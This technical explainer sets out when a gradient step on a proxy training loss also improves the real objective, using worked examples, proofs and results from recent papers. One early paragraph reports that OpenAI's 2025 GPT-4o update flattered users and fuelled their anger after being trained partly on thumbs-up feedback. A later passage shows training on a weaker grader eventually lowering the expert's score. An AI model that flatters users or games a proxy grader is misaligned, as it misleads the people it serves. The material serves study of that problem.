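# When does a training step on a proxy loss also improve the real objective?

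## What are a proxy loss and a decision risk, and how can one fall while the other rises?

A proxy loss, which many papers call a "surrogate loss", is a number that training lowers in place of the real objective, which is what the designers want. For example, a developer who wants a language model to answer questions correctly usually trains it to give high probability to answers that people have written, in the hope that its own answers will be correct. This often works, but the proxy and the real objective are different functions of the same model, so a change that improves one can worsen the other. The name "loss-metric mismatch" for this problem comes from *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* (2019), where an image classifier's training loss and its error on test images follow differently shaped curves.

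### Policy, reward and loss

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for every input. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own actions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts with the example of a thermostat. The input is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the action is a whole response. The parameters, written θ, are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and their values determine every probability the policy assigns.

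Let r(X, A) be the score of output A on input X, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The task reward is the average score that the policy earns:

J(θ) = E[r(X, A)]

Here E is the average over the inputs that occur in evaluation and over the policy's random choice of output. Shen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Updates Improve Decisions?*, defines the decision risk as the negative of the real objective, D(θ) = −J(θ), so that lower is better, as with a loss.

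Training works from examples. An example τ may be a demonstration (a response for the model to copy), a rollout (a response or episode that the model itself produced, together with its reward) or a preference pair (two responses to one prompt, with a record of which one a judge preferred). Each example has its own loss ℓ(θ; τ). For a demonstration this is typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated response. The proxy loss is the average over the whole population of examples:

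L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; τ)]

L averages over training data, while D averages over the inputs met in evaluation and what the model does with them. A loss can be a proxy even if it includes the true reward. As Shen points out, "proxy" describes the loss's role, which is to supply the update, and a reward-based loss can still differ from D in how it weights or samples examples, or in the penalties that developers add.

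### Why developers rarely train on the decision risk

The simplest reason to train on a proxy is that people can't grade as many samples as training needs. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied two tasks that only an expert can grade well, writing short stories and planning experiments in AI alignment research. They used a strong language model in place of the expert and trained smaller models directly on its scores. The scores rose by 39 points on the stories and 18 on the plans, but the training used on the order of 100,000 graded samples, far more than a handful of human experts could grade. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its responses, has the same problem. It samples huge numbers of responses, too fast for people to rate, so developers train a second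 model to predict the ratings and optimise those predictions instead, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

Another obstacle is that training by gradients requires knowing how the score changes when the parameters shift slightly, but many scores apply to finished text, which changes in jumps. Examples are BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a reference, and the verdict of a language model acting as judge. *Uncovering Scaling Laws for Large Language Models via Inverse Problems* (2025) notes that such metrics have no straightforward gradient with respect to the parameters. However, J is an average over random outputs, and the probabilities of those outputs normally vary smoothly with θ, so J can have a gradient even where r has none. Sampling methods can estimate that gradient, but the estimates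 are noisy. If the developer scores only the model's single most probable answer, accuracy stays flat until a different answer becomes the most probable, and then it jumps.

Sometimes the real reward can be observed only once a model is in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the company's main chat model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. Before release, the offline evaluations, which OpenAI treats as "a proxy for how useful our model is", generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the evaluation and trial results. It completed the rollout on 25 April 2025, saw the problem by that Sunday and started a full rollback on the Monday. Its early assessment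 was that several changes together caused the problem, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

### Gradients, steps and gains

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent therefore moves the parameters the opposite way:

θ⁺ = θ − ηg

where g is a gradient of the loss and η, the step size or learning rate, sets how far to go. Often a developer freezes most of the model and trains only a part of it. The directions in which the trainable part can move make up the update space, and only the components of a gradient that lie in that space affect the step.

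The inner product of two gradients is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If the gradients of L and D have a positive inner product, a small enough step in the direction of steepest descent on L also reduces D. The cosine is the inner product divided by the product of the gradients' lengths. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions), regardless of how steep either slope is.

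In practice g comes from one example or a small batch. The population gradient, the gradient of L itself, is the average of the examples' gradients over the whole population, and a single example can point somewhere quite different. This matters for how one scores a step. Shen measures each step, whatever example produced it, by its effect on the two population quantities. The proxy gain and the decision gain are

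Λ = L(θ) − L(θ⁺)

U = D(θ) − D(θ⁺) = J(θ⁺) − J(θ)

Shen calls them learnability (Λ) and decision utility (U). Each is positive when its objective improves, and transfer means that a positive Λ comes with a positive U.

### Two questions and one update

Suppose a model answers two questions, and gives the right answer with probability 0.50 on the easy one and 0.01 on the hard one. The proxy loss is the mean log loss, which is the average of −ln p over the two questions, where p is the probability the model gives the right answer. The task reward is the expected share of questions it answers correctly.

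An update changes the probability of a right answer to 0.40 on the easy question and 0.05 on the hard one. Log loss rises from 0.69 to 0.92 on the easy question and falls from 4.61 to 3.00 on the hard one. The fall is larger because the change in log loss depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old, and 0.05 is five times 0.01. The mean loss drops from 2.65 to 1.96, a proxy gain of 0.69, but the expected share of right answers also drops, from 0.255 to 0.225, so the decision gain is −0.030.

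Gradient descent can make this move if the questions share parameters, even though raising both probabilities would also lower the loss. Suppose the model has a single trainable parameter s, and raising s by 1 lowers the log-odds of the right answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 0.405 on the easy question and raises them by 1.651 on the hard one. At s = 0, the slope of L along s is −0.716 and the slope of D is +0.043. Gradient descent on L therefore increases s, and a step size of about 1.4 takes it from 0 to 1, which gives the probabilities above.

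With the same numbers, the loss on a single question can slope in the opposite direction from the population loss. The slope is +0.203 for the easy question and −1.634 for the hard one, which average to −0.716. A small step on the easy question alone would lower s, which would raise L and lower D, so the proxy gain would be negative and the decision gain positive.

The conflict would disappear if each question had its own parameter. With the two log-odds as separate parameters, the gradient of L is (−0.250, −0.495) and that of D is (−0.125, −0.005). Their inner product is 0.034 and their cosine is 0.49. A gradient descent step on the population loss then raises both probabilities.

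### Falling loss and falling scores in trained models

Real models show the same divergence. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked Pythia, a family of language models with published training checkpoints, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is Mary, the name that occurs once. In the 160-million-parameter model, the loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 at training step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Yet at step 2,000 the model preferred the right name on only 31.7 per cent of prompts, where guessing would give 50. It later recovered to near-perfect accuracy. Nine further runs with other random seeds, data orders or starting parameters also dipped below chance. Interventions inside the model suggest that the dip occurred because components that copy the repeated name were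 already working when the component that later suppresses that name had barely developed. The task is narrow, so a loss averaged over general text is unlikely to reflect the dip much.

The proxy loss can also rise much more than the decision risk. Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *When Mean CE Fails*, fine-tuned a small model on 120 invented facts and tested it on rephrased questions. (CE is cross-entropy, the mean log loss per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word.) Between the fifth and twelfth pass through the data, the mean loss on the test questions rose by 60 per cent, while the rate of failed answers rose only from 12.4 to 15.2 per cent. The median loss stayed near zero, but a few tokens that the model predicted very badly pulled up the mean, much as the hard question does in the example above.

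Loss can still be a good guide in general. When Guo and colleagues compared ordinary training runs that differed only in model size, learning rate and duration, ranking them by mean loss gave almost the same order as a language-model judge's ranking (rank correlation −0.98). *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding--Generation Trade-off?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.92 between final loss and task score across 47 configurations of a model that handles both text and images, although loss put 74 of the 1,081 possible pairs in the wrong order. These comparisons are between whole runs or checkpoints far apart, so many individual updates could still lower the loss and hurt the task.

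### One step, a run of steps, and the minimum

The question "Does lowering the proxy help?" can mean three things, and each has a different answer in the two-question model. The table shows what happens as gradient descent on s continues with the same step size.

| Updates | Right on easy | Right on hard | Mean log loss | Expected share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 2.65 | 0.255 |
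| 1 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 1.96 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.314 | 0.195 | 1.40 | 0.255 |
| 3 | 0.254 | 0.449 | 1.09 | 0.351 |
| 4 | 0.223 | 0.621 | 0.99 | 0.422 |
| Loss at its minimum | 0.187 | 0.800 | 0.95 | 0.494 |

Whether a single step helps depends on Λ and U at the current parameters. The combined effect of several steps is the sum of their decision gains, which equals the difference in D between start and finish. Here the first step does harm, but the model does about as well after two updates as it did at the start, and clearly better after three. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) reports a similar pattern in speech-recognition models. During fine-tuning, recognition can get much worse within the first few updates and then recover quickly, although at the highest learning rate it recovers only partly and ends up worse than before training.

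The reverse order is also possible. Ye and Benton also trained their models on a weaker grader's scores instead of the expert's. The expert's score rose at first, then began to fall within a few hundred steps, so a developer who checked only the early steps would have missed the decline. Even at the best checkpoint before the decline, the models had gained only 8 per cent as much on stories, and 39 per cent as much on research plans, as models trained directly on the expert's scores.

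An older body of theory covers whether fully minimising a proxy helps. As Shen notes, it compares both risks with their best achievable values and does not consider the direction or size of any particular step. In the two-question model, the answer depends on what the parameters allow. With the single parameter s, the lowest possible loss gives a share of 0.494, while a larger s, near 5, would give 0.546 at a higher loss. With a separate parameter for each question, both probabilities can approach 1, and the loss and the decision risk approach their best values together.

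## When does one small step on the proxy lower the decision risk?

A small step on the proxy lowers the decision risk if the gradient behind the step has a positive inner product with the gradient of D. This holds because, over a short enough distance, a smooth function is almost a straight slope. If the parameters move by a small displacement Δ, then

D(θ + Δ) ≈ D(θ) + ⟨∇D(θ), Δ⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. A gradient step has Δ = −ηg. Let g_L and g_D be the gradients of the proxy loss and the decision risk, keeping only the components that lie in the update space. The two gains are then

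Λ ≈ η⟨g_L, g⟩

U ≈ η⟨g_D, g⟩

The predicted gains are proportional to η, while their errors shrink at least as fast as η², so halving the step halves the predicted gain but cuts the error to about a quarter or less. If ⟨g_D, g⟩ is positive, U is also positive for every sufficiently small step. If it is negative, every sufficiently small step does harm. If it is zero, the outcome depends on curvature. Curvature also determines how small the step must be in the first two cases.

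For a step on the population loss, g is g_L. The proxy gain is then about η‖g_L‖², where ‖·‖ is a vector's length, and the decision gain is about η⟨g_D, g_L⟩. So this step lowers the decision risk if the cosine between the two gradients is positive.

### A two-parameter example

Suppose a model has just two parameters, x and y, with

L = ½[(x − 2)² + (y − 1)²]

D = ½[(x − 2)² + 6y²]

Both functions are lowest at x = 2, but L is lowest at y = 1 and D at y = 0. Training starts from (0, 0), where g_L = (−2, −1) and g_D = (−2, 0). Their inner product is 4, and the angle between them is 26.6 degrees (cosine 0.894).

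A gradient step on L moves the model to (2η, η). With η = 0.1, the first-order rule predicts a proxy gain of 0.5 and a decision gain of 0.4, and the true gains are 0.475 and 0.35. With η = 0.01, the predictions are 0.05 and 0.04, and the true gains are 0.0498 and 0.0395. Making the step ten times shorter makes the errors a hundred times smaller. To first order, all of the decision gain comes from x, because the decision risk is flat in y at y = 0. The movement in y still accounts for a fifth of the predicted proxy gain.

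### The calibration scale and the calibration gap

The cosine measures the angle between the gradients but gives no idea how much decision gain to expect from a given proxy gain. For that, Shen looks for the nonnegative multiple of g_L that comes closest to g_D. Minimising ‖g_D − c g_L‖ over c ≥ 0 gives the calibration scale, and the distance left over is the calibration gap:

c = max(⟨g_D, g_L⟩, 0) / ‖g_L‖²

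κ = ‖g_D − c g_L‖

In the example c = 4/5 = 0.8. The remainder g_D − c g_L is (−0.4, 0.8), so κ = 0.894. (It is a coincidence that the cosine has the same value.)

The scale works like an exchange rate. A small step on the population loss buys 0.8 units of decision gain for each unit of proxy gain. Other steps can depart from this rate, and to first order the departure is

U − cΛ ≈ η⟨g_D − c g_L, g⟩

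which can't exceed ηκ‖g‖ in size. It vanishes for the population step in the example because the remainder is at right angles to g_L.

The gap has the same units as g_D, so it is easier to interpret when divided by ‖g_D‖. In the example this ratio is 0.447, the sine of the angle between the gradients. If the inner product is zero or negative, c is 0 and the gap equals the length of g_D. A gap of zero does not guarantee transfer. If the developer freezes x and trains only y, then g_L is −1 and g_D is 0, so both c and κ are zero, and a small step on L produces no first-order decision gain. If the developer freezes y and trains only x, both gradients are −2, c is 1, the gap is 0, and any small step that lowers L lowers D by the same amount.

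### When does every improving direction help?

Developers rarely follow the population gradient exactly, so a stronger guarantee would be useful: that any small move that lowers L also lowers D. Shen proves that this requires the two gradients to point in exactly the same direction. If g_L is not zero, the following two statements are equivalent:

1. For every v in the update space, if ⟨g_L, v⟩ > 0 then ⟨g_D, v⟩ > 0.
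2. g_D = c g_L for some c > 0.

Here v takes the place of the gradient in an update, so the model moves along −v.

One half of the proof is immediate. If g_D = c g_L with c > 0, then ⟨g_D, v⟩ = c⟨g_L, v⟩, which has the same sign as ⟨g_L, v⟩.

For the other half, split g_D into a part along g_L and a part b at right angles to it, so that g_D = a g_L + b. Suppose b is not zero, and consider v = g_L − λb for some positive number λ. Since b is at right angles to g_L,

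⟨g_L, v⟩ = ‖g_L‖²

⟨g_D, v⟩ = ⟨g_D, g_L⟩ − λ‖b‖²

The first is positive for every λ, and the second is negative once λ exceeds ⟨g_D, g_L⟩/‖b‖². For such λ, v lowers L and raises D, which contradicts the first statement, so b must be zero. Therefore g_D = a g_L, and choosing v = g_L shows that a is positive.

The proof also shows how to find a harmful direction. In the two-parameter example, b is the remainder (−0.4, 0.8), and the threshold for λ is 4/0.8 = 5. Taking λ = 6 gives v = (0.4, −5.8), so the model moves along (−0.4, 5.8). Per unit of this displacement, L falls at a rate of 5 and D rises at a rate of 0.8. Moving a thousandth of the way, to (−0.0004, 0.0058), lowers L by 0.00498 and raises D by 0.00090. The small move in x raises both L and D. The large move in y more than offsets the rise in L, but it doesn't offset the rise in D, because to first order D depends only on x.

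The two-question model in the previous section has another harmful direction. When each question had its own parameter, a step on the population loss helped, but with the single shared parameter s, the only direction that lowered the loss was harmful.

If a direction is drawn uniformly at random from those that lower L to first order, the chance that it raises D is the angle between the two gradients divided by 180 degrees, whatever the number of parameters. That chance is 15 per cent in the two-parameter example. In one test on a small language model, Shen measured a cosine of only 0.074, which would make it 48 per cent. Real updates, unlike random directions, tend to lean towards g_L, because gradients from training examples average to it. A step is certain to lower D to first order if the angle between its g and g_L, plus the angle between g_L and g_D, is less than 90 degrees. In the two-parameter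 example this covers every step whose g is within 63.4 degrees of g_L. The harmful v above is outside that range, at 67.4 degrees.

### Steps on single examples

A positive cosine between g_L and g_D guarantees only that a small enough gradient step on the population loss lowers the decision risk. To see how much worse a step on a single example can be, suppose the two-parameter model's training set consists of two equally common examples, and the loss on each is half the squared distance from (x, y) to a target point. If the targets are (−0.4, 5.8) and (4.4, −3.8), their midpoint is (2, 1), and the average loss is L plus a constant, which doesn't affect any gradient.

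At (0, 0), a small step on either example moves the model towards that example's target. The table gives the gains per unit of step size.

| Step on | Direction of movement | Proxy gain | Decision gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | (−0.4, 5.8) | 5 | −0.8 |
| Second example | (4.4, −3.8) | 5 | 8.8 |
| Population | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |

Steps on the two examples lower the proxy loss equally fast, but one of them raises the decision risk, so a developer could not identify the harmful step by its proxy gain. Their average decision gain is 4, the same as for the population step, because the average of the inner products equals the inner product with the average gradient. Stochastic gradient descent therefore lowers the decision risk on average here if the step is small enough, even though half of the individual steps raise it.

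Larger batches make harmful steps rarer. In this training set, a batch is harmful to first order only if copies of the first example make up more than about 92 per cent of it. The chance of that is one in two for a single example, one in 16 for a random batch of four and one in 256 for a random batch of eight.

A different training set can avoid the problem without changing L or D. If the targets are (1, 3) and (3, −1), their midpoint is again (2, 1), so the gradients, the cosine and the gap are unchanged. The decision gains are now 2 and 6, so both examples help. Shen notes that if transfer matters only for a fixed pool of candidate examples, it is enough to check the sign of each candidate's decision gain. Collinearity is needed only if every combination of their gradients has to transfer. A low cosine therefore means that harm is possible, but the actual harm depends on how widely the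 example gradients spread and in which directions.

### Optimisers that change the direction

Plain gradient descent moves the model straight along −g, but the optimisers that developers use for large models usually don't. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so parameters with small gradients move further than they would under gradient descent. Muon approximately orthogonalises the averaged gradient of each weight matrix, which gives the matrix's independent directions about the same strength. Both also use gradients from earlier steps, which were computed at different parameter values and on different examples.

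The test for such an optimiser must therefore use the displacement Δ that it actually produces:

U ≈ −⟨g_D, Δ⟩

A small Adam step on L can raise the decision risk D even when the gradients of L and D have a positive cosine. Let their population gradients be g_L = (3, 1) and g_D = (1, −2). The inner product is 1, so a small gradient step on L lowers D. Given the exact g_L, Adam's first step moves each parameter by almost exactly η, against the sign of its gradient, so Δ is about (−η, −η). This lowers L by about 4η but raises D by about η.

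Shen extends the comparison of U with cΛ to any displacement Δ within the update space by replacing η‖g‖ with the length of Δ. To compare several candidate examples this way, a developer must compute every update from the same optimiser state, because otherwise the differences between updates partly reflect earlier steps. The collinearity theorem already covers every direction in the update space, so it needs no change. If g_D is a positive multiple of g_L, any displacement with a first-order proxy gain also has a first-order decision gain, whichever optimiser produced it.

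### The same rule for policies

For a policy the first-order rule can also be written without gradients, as a covariance between two scores. Let s(X, A) be any score of output A on input X. Tilting the policy towards s means multiplying each output's probability by exp(t·s) and rescaling so that the probabilities again sum to 1:

π_t(A | X) = π(A | X) exp(t·s(X, A)) / Z_t(X)

where Z_t(X) is the sum that does the rescaling. At t = 0, the multiplication raises the probability of A at the rate π(A | X)·s(X, A), and the rescaling lowers it at the rate π(A | X)·E[s | X]. Multiplying the difference by the reward and summing over the outputs gives

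d/dt E[r | X] = E[(s − E[s | X])·r | X] = Cov(s, r | X)

The task reward J changes at a rate equal to the average of this covariance over inputs. A small tilt towards s therefore helps if, among the model's current responses to the same prompt, those with higher scores tend to earn higher rewards. Differences in score between prompts have no effect. For example, a score that depends only on how easy the prompt is would correlate with reward across a dataset, but tilting towards it would change nothing, because all responses to a given prompt would get the same score.

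For example, suppose a model answers one prompt in four ways, and s is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one.

| Response | Probability | Reward r | Length score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Long and right | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Short and wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long and wrong | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The covariance of length with the reward is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1, so favouring length lowers the reward. A tilt of t = 0.1 reduces the share of right answers from 0.600 to 0.590, as the rule predicts. If a grader gives one point for a right answer and one point for length, the covariance of its score with the reward is 0.24 − 0.1 = 0.14, so a small tilt towards that score raises the reward despite the bias towards length. A small tilt stops helping once the grader weights length 2.4 times as heavily as correctness.

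Tilting towards s raises the average of s at a rate equal to its variance, so the decision gain per unit of proxy gain is Cov(s, r)/Var(s). This ratio is the slope of a regression of reward on score, and it plays the same role here as the calibration scale. For the biased grader it is 0.14/0.29, or about 0.48.

The two forms of the rule are equivalent because a small displacement Δ changes the log-probability of each output by about ⟨∇log π(A | X), Δ⟩, so every small parameter step is a tilt with that quantity as its score. A network with shared parameters usually can't produce the exact tilt defined by a grader's scores, because raising one response's probability also changes others. The effect on the decision risk therefore depends on the covariance between the reward and the score of the tilt that the step actually produces.

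This explains the failure in the two-question model. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, expected reward rises with the log-odds of the right answer at the rate p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering correctly. This rate is 0.25 for the easy question (p = 0.50) and 0.0099 for the hard one (p = 0.01), so a given small change in log-odds changed expected reward about 25 times as much on the easy question. The shared parameter raised the hard question's log-odds only about four times as fast as it lowered the easy one's, so expected reward fell more on the easy question than it rose on the hard one.

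### Pseudogradients and test-time training

In *Pseudogradient adaptation and training algorithms*, Tsypkin and Polyak (1973) built a theory of learning algorithms on the idea that an update need only point roughly the right way. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016) restates their condition that a random update vector is a pseudogradient of a function if, on average, it makes an acute angle with the function's true gradient. Individual vectors may point the wrong way, as the update from the first training example does in the two-parameter model. The process converges to a critical point, where the gradient is zero, if the function is smooth and bounded below, the pseudogradients satisfy mild bounds, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, such as 1/t at step t.

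The translation system in the 2016 paper meets the condition because its update is a random estimate of the objective's true gradient. A proxy gradient is not guaranteed to meet it, and the convergence theorem can be used for D only if the angle between the gradients of L and D is acute at every point that training visits. In the two-parameter example, the angle is acute at the start, but at (2, 0.5) the gradients of L and D are (0, −0.5) and (0, 3), which point in opposite directions. Optimisation researchers still use conditions of this kind. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) proves that a fixed step size gives descent with inexact gradients that satisfy an angle condition, provided the step is below a limit set by the constants in that condition and the function's smoothness.

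Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, applied the same reasoning to a proxy that needs no labels. Before their image classifier classifies a test image, it rotates the image by multiples of 90 degrees and trains itself to predict the angle. This training updates the network's early layers, which both tasks share, and is meant to lower the classification loss as well.

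Their theorem assumes that the classification loss is convex and has smoothness constant β, and that the gradients of both losses are never longer than some number G. If the inner product of the two gradients on a test image exceeds a positive number ε, then one step on the rotation loss with η = ε/(βG²) lowers the classification loss on that image. The heart of the proof is the inequality

fall in classification loss ≥ η⟨g_D, g⟩ − ½βη²‖g‖²

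where g_D is here the gradient of the classification loss and g that of the rotation loss. With the stated step size, the right-hand side is more than ε²/(2βG²), which is positive. Sun and colleagues use convexity in their own proof, but this substitution works without it. That makes the result more relevant to neural networks, whose losses are not convex. A user still couldn't check the condition on a new image, because the gradient of the classification loss depends on the missing label.

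In a toy version of their model, two linear prediction heads, one for the main task and one for the self-supervised task, use the same features and have weights v and w. The inner product of their loss gradients equals the product of the two prediction errors, times v·w, times the squared length of the input. It is positive if the errors have the same sign and v·w is positive. A small step that reduces the error on the self-supervised task then also reduces the error on the main task.

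Sun and colleagues then measured the relationship in a real network. They made 75 versions of the CIFAR-10 test set of small photographs by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. For each version, they compared the average inner product on the shared layers with the reduction in classification error. The correlation was 0.93 when the model took ten steps on each image and then reset its parameters, and 0.89 when it took one step per image and kept the changes.

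These correlations are high, but each point averages over a whole test set, so they are evidence about which kinds of corruption benefit and only weak evidence about single images. An inner product also grows with the lengths of the gradients. Heavily corrupted images probably produce longer gradients and leave more errors to remove, so severity alone could account for part of the correlation. Comparing cosines would have reduced this problem.

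Results on video frames show more concretely when the proxy stops being informative. Training on rotations at test time raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5 to 21.6 per cent and on ships from 66.7 to 77.8 per cent, but left airplanes at 70.2 per cent. Sun and colleagues found that most of the airplane frames had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation, so the model could lower its rotation loss on them without learning anything useful about airplanes. An airplane against the sky can also look plausible at any angle.

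Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, later made the stronger assumption that the main task's gradient equals the self-supervised gradient plus random noise with mean zero. Apart from the noise, this is Shen's collinearity condition with a scale of 1. Averaging the self-supervised gradient over the last k frames reduces the noise, but older frames resemble the current one less and so bias the gradient. Their bound on the main task's remaining error has one term that falls as 1/k and another that grows as k², so an intermediate window is best.

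Their experiments, in which the model reconstructs hidden parts of each frame, fit this pattern. Test-time training with a window of 16 frames (1.6 seconds) raised a standard score for outlining individual objects from 16.7 to 37.6 on three long videos. Training in advance on all the frames of each video gave only 33.6. On a set of driving videos, shuffling the frames made the method worse than no test-time training, because the frames in the window no longer resembled the one the model had to label.

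## How large can a step be before curvature cancels the gain?

A positive inner product between g_D and g guarantees a decision gain only for short enough steps, because the gradient of D changes as the parameters move. How short the step must be depends on a bound on how fast that gradient changes. The usual assumption is that D has a smoothness constant β_D, meaning that if the parameters move a distance d, the gradient of D changes by at most β_D·d in norm.

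Suppose the model has completed a fraction t of the step from θ to θ − ηg. It has moved a distance tη‖g‖, so the gradient of D has changed by at most β_D·tη‖g‖. At the start, D falls at a rate of η⟨g_D, g⟩ per unit of t, and the change in the gradient can reduce that rate by at most β_D·tη²‖g‖². Adding this up as t goes from 0 to 1 gives

U ≥ η⟨g_D, g⟩ − ½β_D η²‖g‖²

Optimisation researchers call this inequality the descent lemma, and the theorem on test-time training in the previous section rests on it. The gain grows with η but the possible loss grows with η², so the right-hand side is positive for

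0 < η < 2⟨g_D, g⟩ / (β_D‖g‖²)

### Steps that lower the proxy and raise the decision risk

In the two-parameter example, a step on the population loss takes the model from (0, 0) to (2η, η). At that point, L = 2.5(1 − η)² and D = 2 − 4η + 5η². The curvature of D is 1 along x and 6 along y, so β_D = 6, and the descent bound guarantees a decision gain of at least 4η − 15η².

| Step size η | Proxy gain | Decision gain | Guaranteed decision gain |
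|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | none |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 | none |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | −1 | none |
| 2.0 | 0 | −12 | none |

L improves for any η below 2, but D improves only for η below 0.8. A step with η between 0.8 and 2 therefore lowers the proxy loss but raises the decision risk, even though the gradients have a cosine of 0.894. Moving in x lowers D by 4η − 2η², while moving in y raises it by 3η². The first effect is much larger for small η, but the second is larger once η exceeds 0.8. A developer who chose the step size by the proxy loss alone would pick η = 1, which takes the model to the minimum of L but raises D from 2 to 3.

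This gap depends on the curvatures of L and D along the step, h_L and h_D, which are 1 and 2 here. If both functions are quadratic and curve upwards along the step, a step of size η on the population loss lowers L when η is below 2/h_L and lowers D when η is below 2c/h_D, where c is the calibration scale (0.8 here). Some step sizes therefore lower L but raise D if h_D is greater than c·h_L, and some raise L but lower D if h_D is smaller than that.

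The descent bound guarantees a gain only for η below 4/15 (about 0.27), a third of the true range. The limit is this low because the bound uses D's largest curvature in any direction, which is 6, while the curvature along the actual step is only 2. Replacing 6 with 2 would make the bound exact.

### Separating misalignment from curvature

Shen bounds the difference between the decision gain and a rescaled proxy gain. For any c ≥ 0,

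|U − cΛ| ≤ η‖g_D − c g_L‖‖g‖ + ½η²(β_D + cβ_L)‖g‖²

If c is the calibration scale, the first term is ηκ‖g‖, the previous section's bound on the effect of misalignment. The second term covers the curvatures of D and L, with c converting L's curvature into units of decision risk. Only the second term shrinks with η², so shorter steps can make curvature negligible, but misalignment stays about as large relative to the gain.

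U is therefore positive whenever cΛ exceeds the right-hand side. For the population step in the example, the right-hand side is 2η + 17η², so this test guarantees U > 0 only for η below about 0.11. That is worse than the descent bound, because it assumes the most harmful g of the given length, whereas misalignment has no first-order effect on the population step. The bound is much tighter for steps on single examples. With the widely separated targets from the previous section, (−0.4, 5.8) and (4.4, −3.8), it allows U to differ from cΛ by up to 5.2 per unit of step size to first order, and the actual differences are −4.8 and 4.8.

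Shen tested the predicted η² scaling by taking steps of several sizes from one checkpoint and measuring how far each gain departed from its first-order prediction. An error proportional to η² has a slope of 2 when plotted against η on log-log axes. For an agent moving around a small grid, the slope was 2.000 for both gains. For a 0.8-billion-parameter language model trained on multiple-choice mathematics questions, it was 2.01 for the proxy gain but 1.34 for the decision gain, whose errors were near the limit of numerical precision. The language-model result supports the scaling for the proxy gain but leaves it uncertain for the decision gain.

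### The squared-cosine rule

The descent bound is highest at half the largest safe step size, where the guaranteed decision gain is

cos²(g_D, g) · ‖g_D‖² / (2β_D)

A step along g_D would have a cosine of 1, so the squared cosine is the share of the best possible guarantee that a proxy step keeps. Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, prove this rule for controllers of fluid flows, which they train with gradients from a learned simulator instead of an accurate solver that needs much more computation. A step with a cosine of 0.70 keeps 49 per cent of the guarantee. At the cosine of 0.074 that Shen measured in a language model, a step keeps about 0.5 per cent, so matching the guarantee of one step along g_D would take roughly 180 steps, even if the gradients and the cosine stayed the same.

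The rule compares guaranteed gains, and the ratio of actual gains can differ. In the two-parameter example the squared cosine is 0.8, so the guaranteed gain from the proxy step is 80 per cent of that from the direct step. But the best step along g_L actually lowers D by 0.8 and the best step along g_D lowers it by 2, a ratio of only 40 per cent. The ratio is lower because the proxy step moves partly along y, where D curves steeply.

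Kong and Fresca also warn that the rule covers a single update at a single state and doesn't predict how well a trained controller will perform. In one of their tests, the learned simulator's gradients had a correlation of 0.996 with the solver's, but training a controller through that simulator without their proposed safeguards made the controller 0.52 per cent worse on the real objective.

Another condition uses the distance between the gradients instead of the angle. You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, study language models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words, and train them with a substitute for the usual reward gradient. In the notation used here, they show that if g is within a distance δ of g_D and is longer than δ, a step lowers D for

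0 < η < 2(‖g‖ − δ) / (β_D‖g‖)

In the two-parameter example, δ is 1 and the condition certifies η below 0.18. But the condition depends on the scale of the proxy loss. Halving L leaves the direction of the step unchanged, but δ and the length of g both become 1.118, so the condition no longer certifies any step. Rescaling the proxy gradient by the calibration scale before measuring the distance avoids this problem.

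### What minibatch noise adds

When each step uses a random minibatch, g varies around its average g_L. Let H be the Hessian of D, the matrix of its second derivatives, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of g, which records how much its entries vary and how they vary together. To second order, the expected change in D is

−η⟨g_D, g_L⟩ + ½η² g_LᵀH g_L + ½η² tr(HΣ)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first two terms are the same as for a step on the population loss. The last term arises because random movements in opposite directions cancel in the slope of D but not in its curvature. If D curves upwards along the noisy directions, the noise makes the average step worse. If D curves downwards along them, which can happen because D need not be convex, the noise helps.

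With the widely separated targets, tr(HΣ) is 144, so the noise adds 72η² to the expected change. A step on a single random example then lowers D on average only if η is below 4/77, or about 0.052, while the limit for the population step is 0.8. Single-example steps lower L on average for η up to 0.30, so the noise increases the ratio of the L limit to the D limit.

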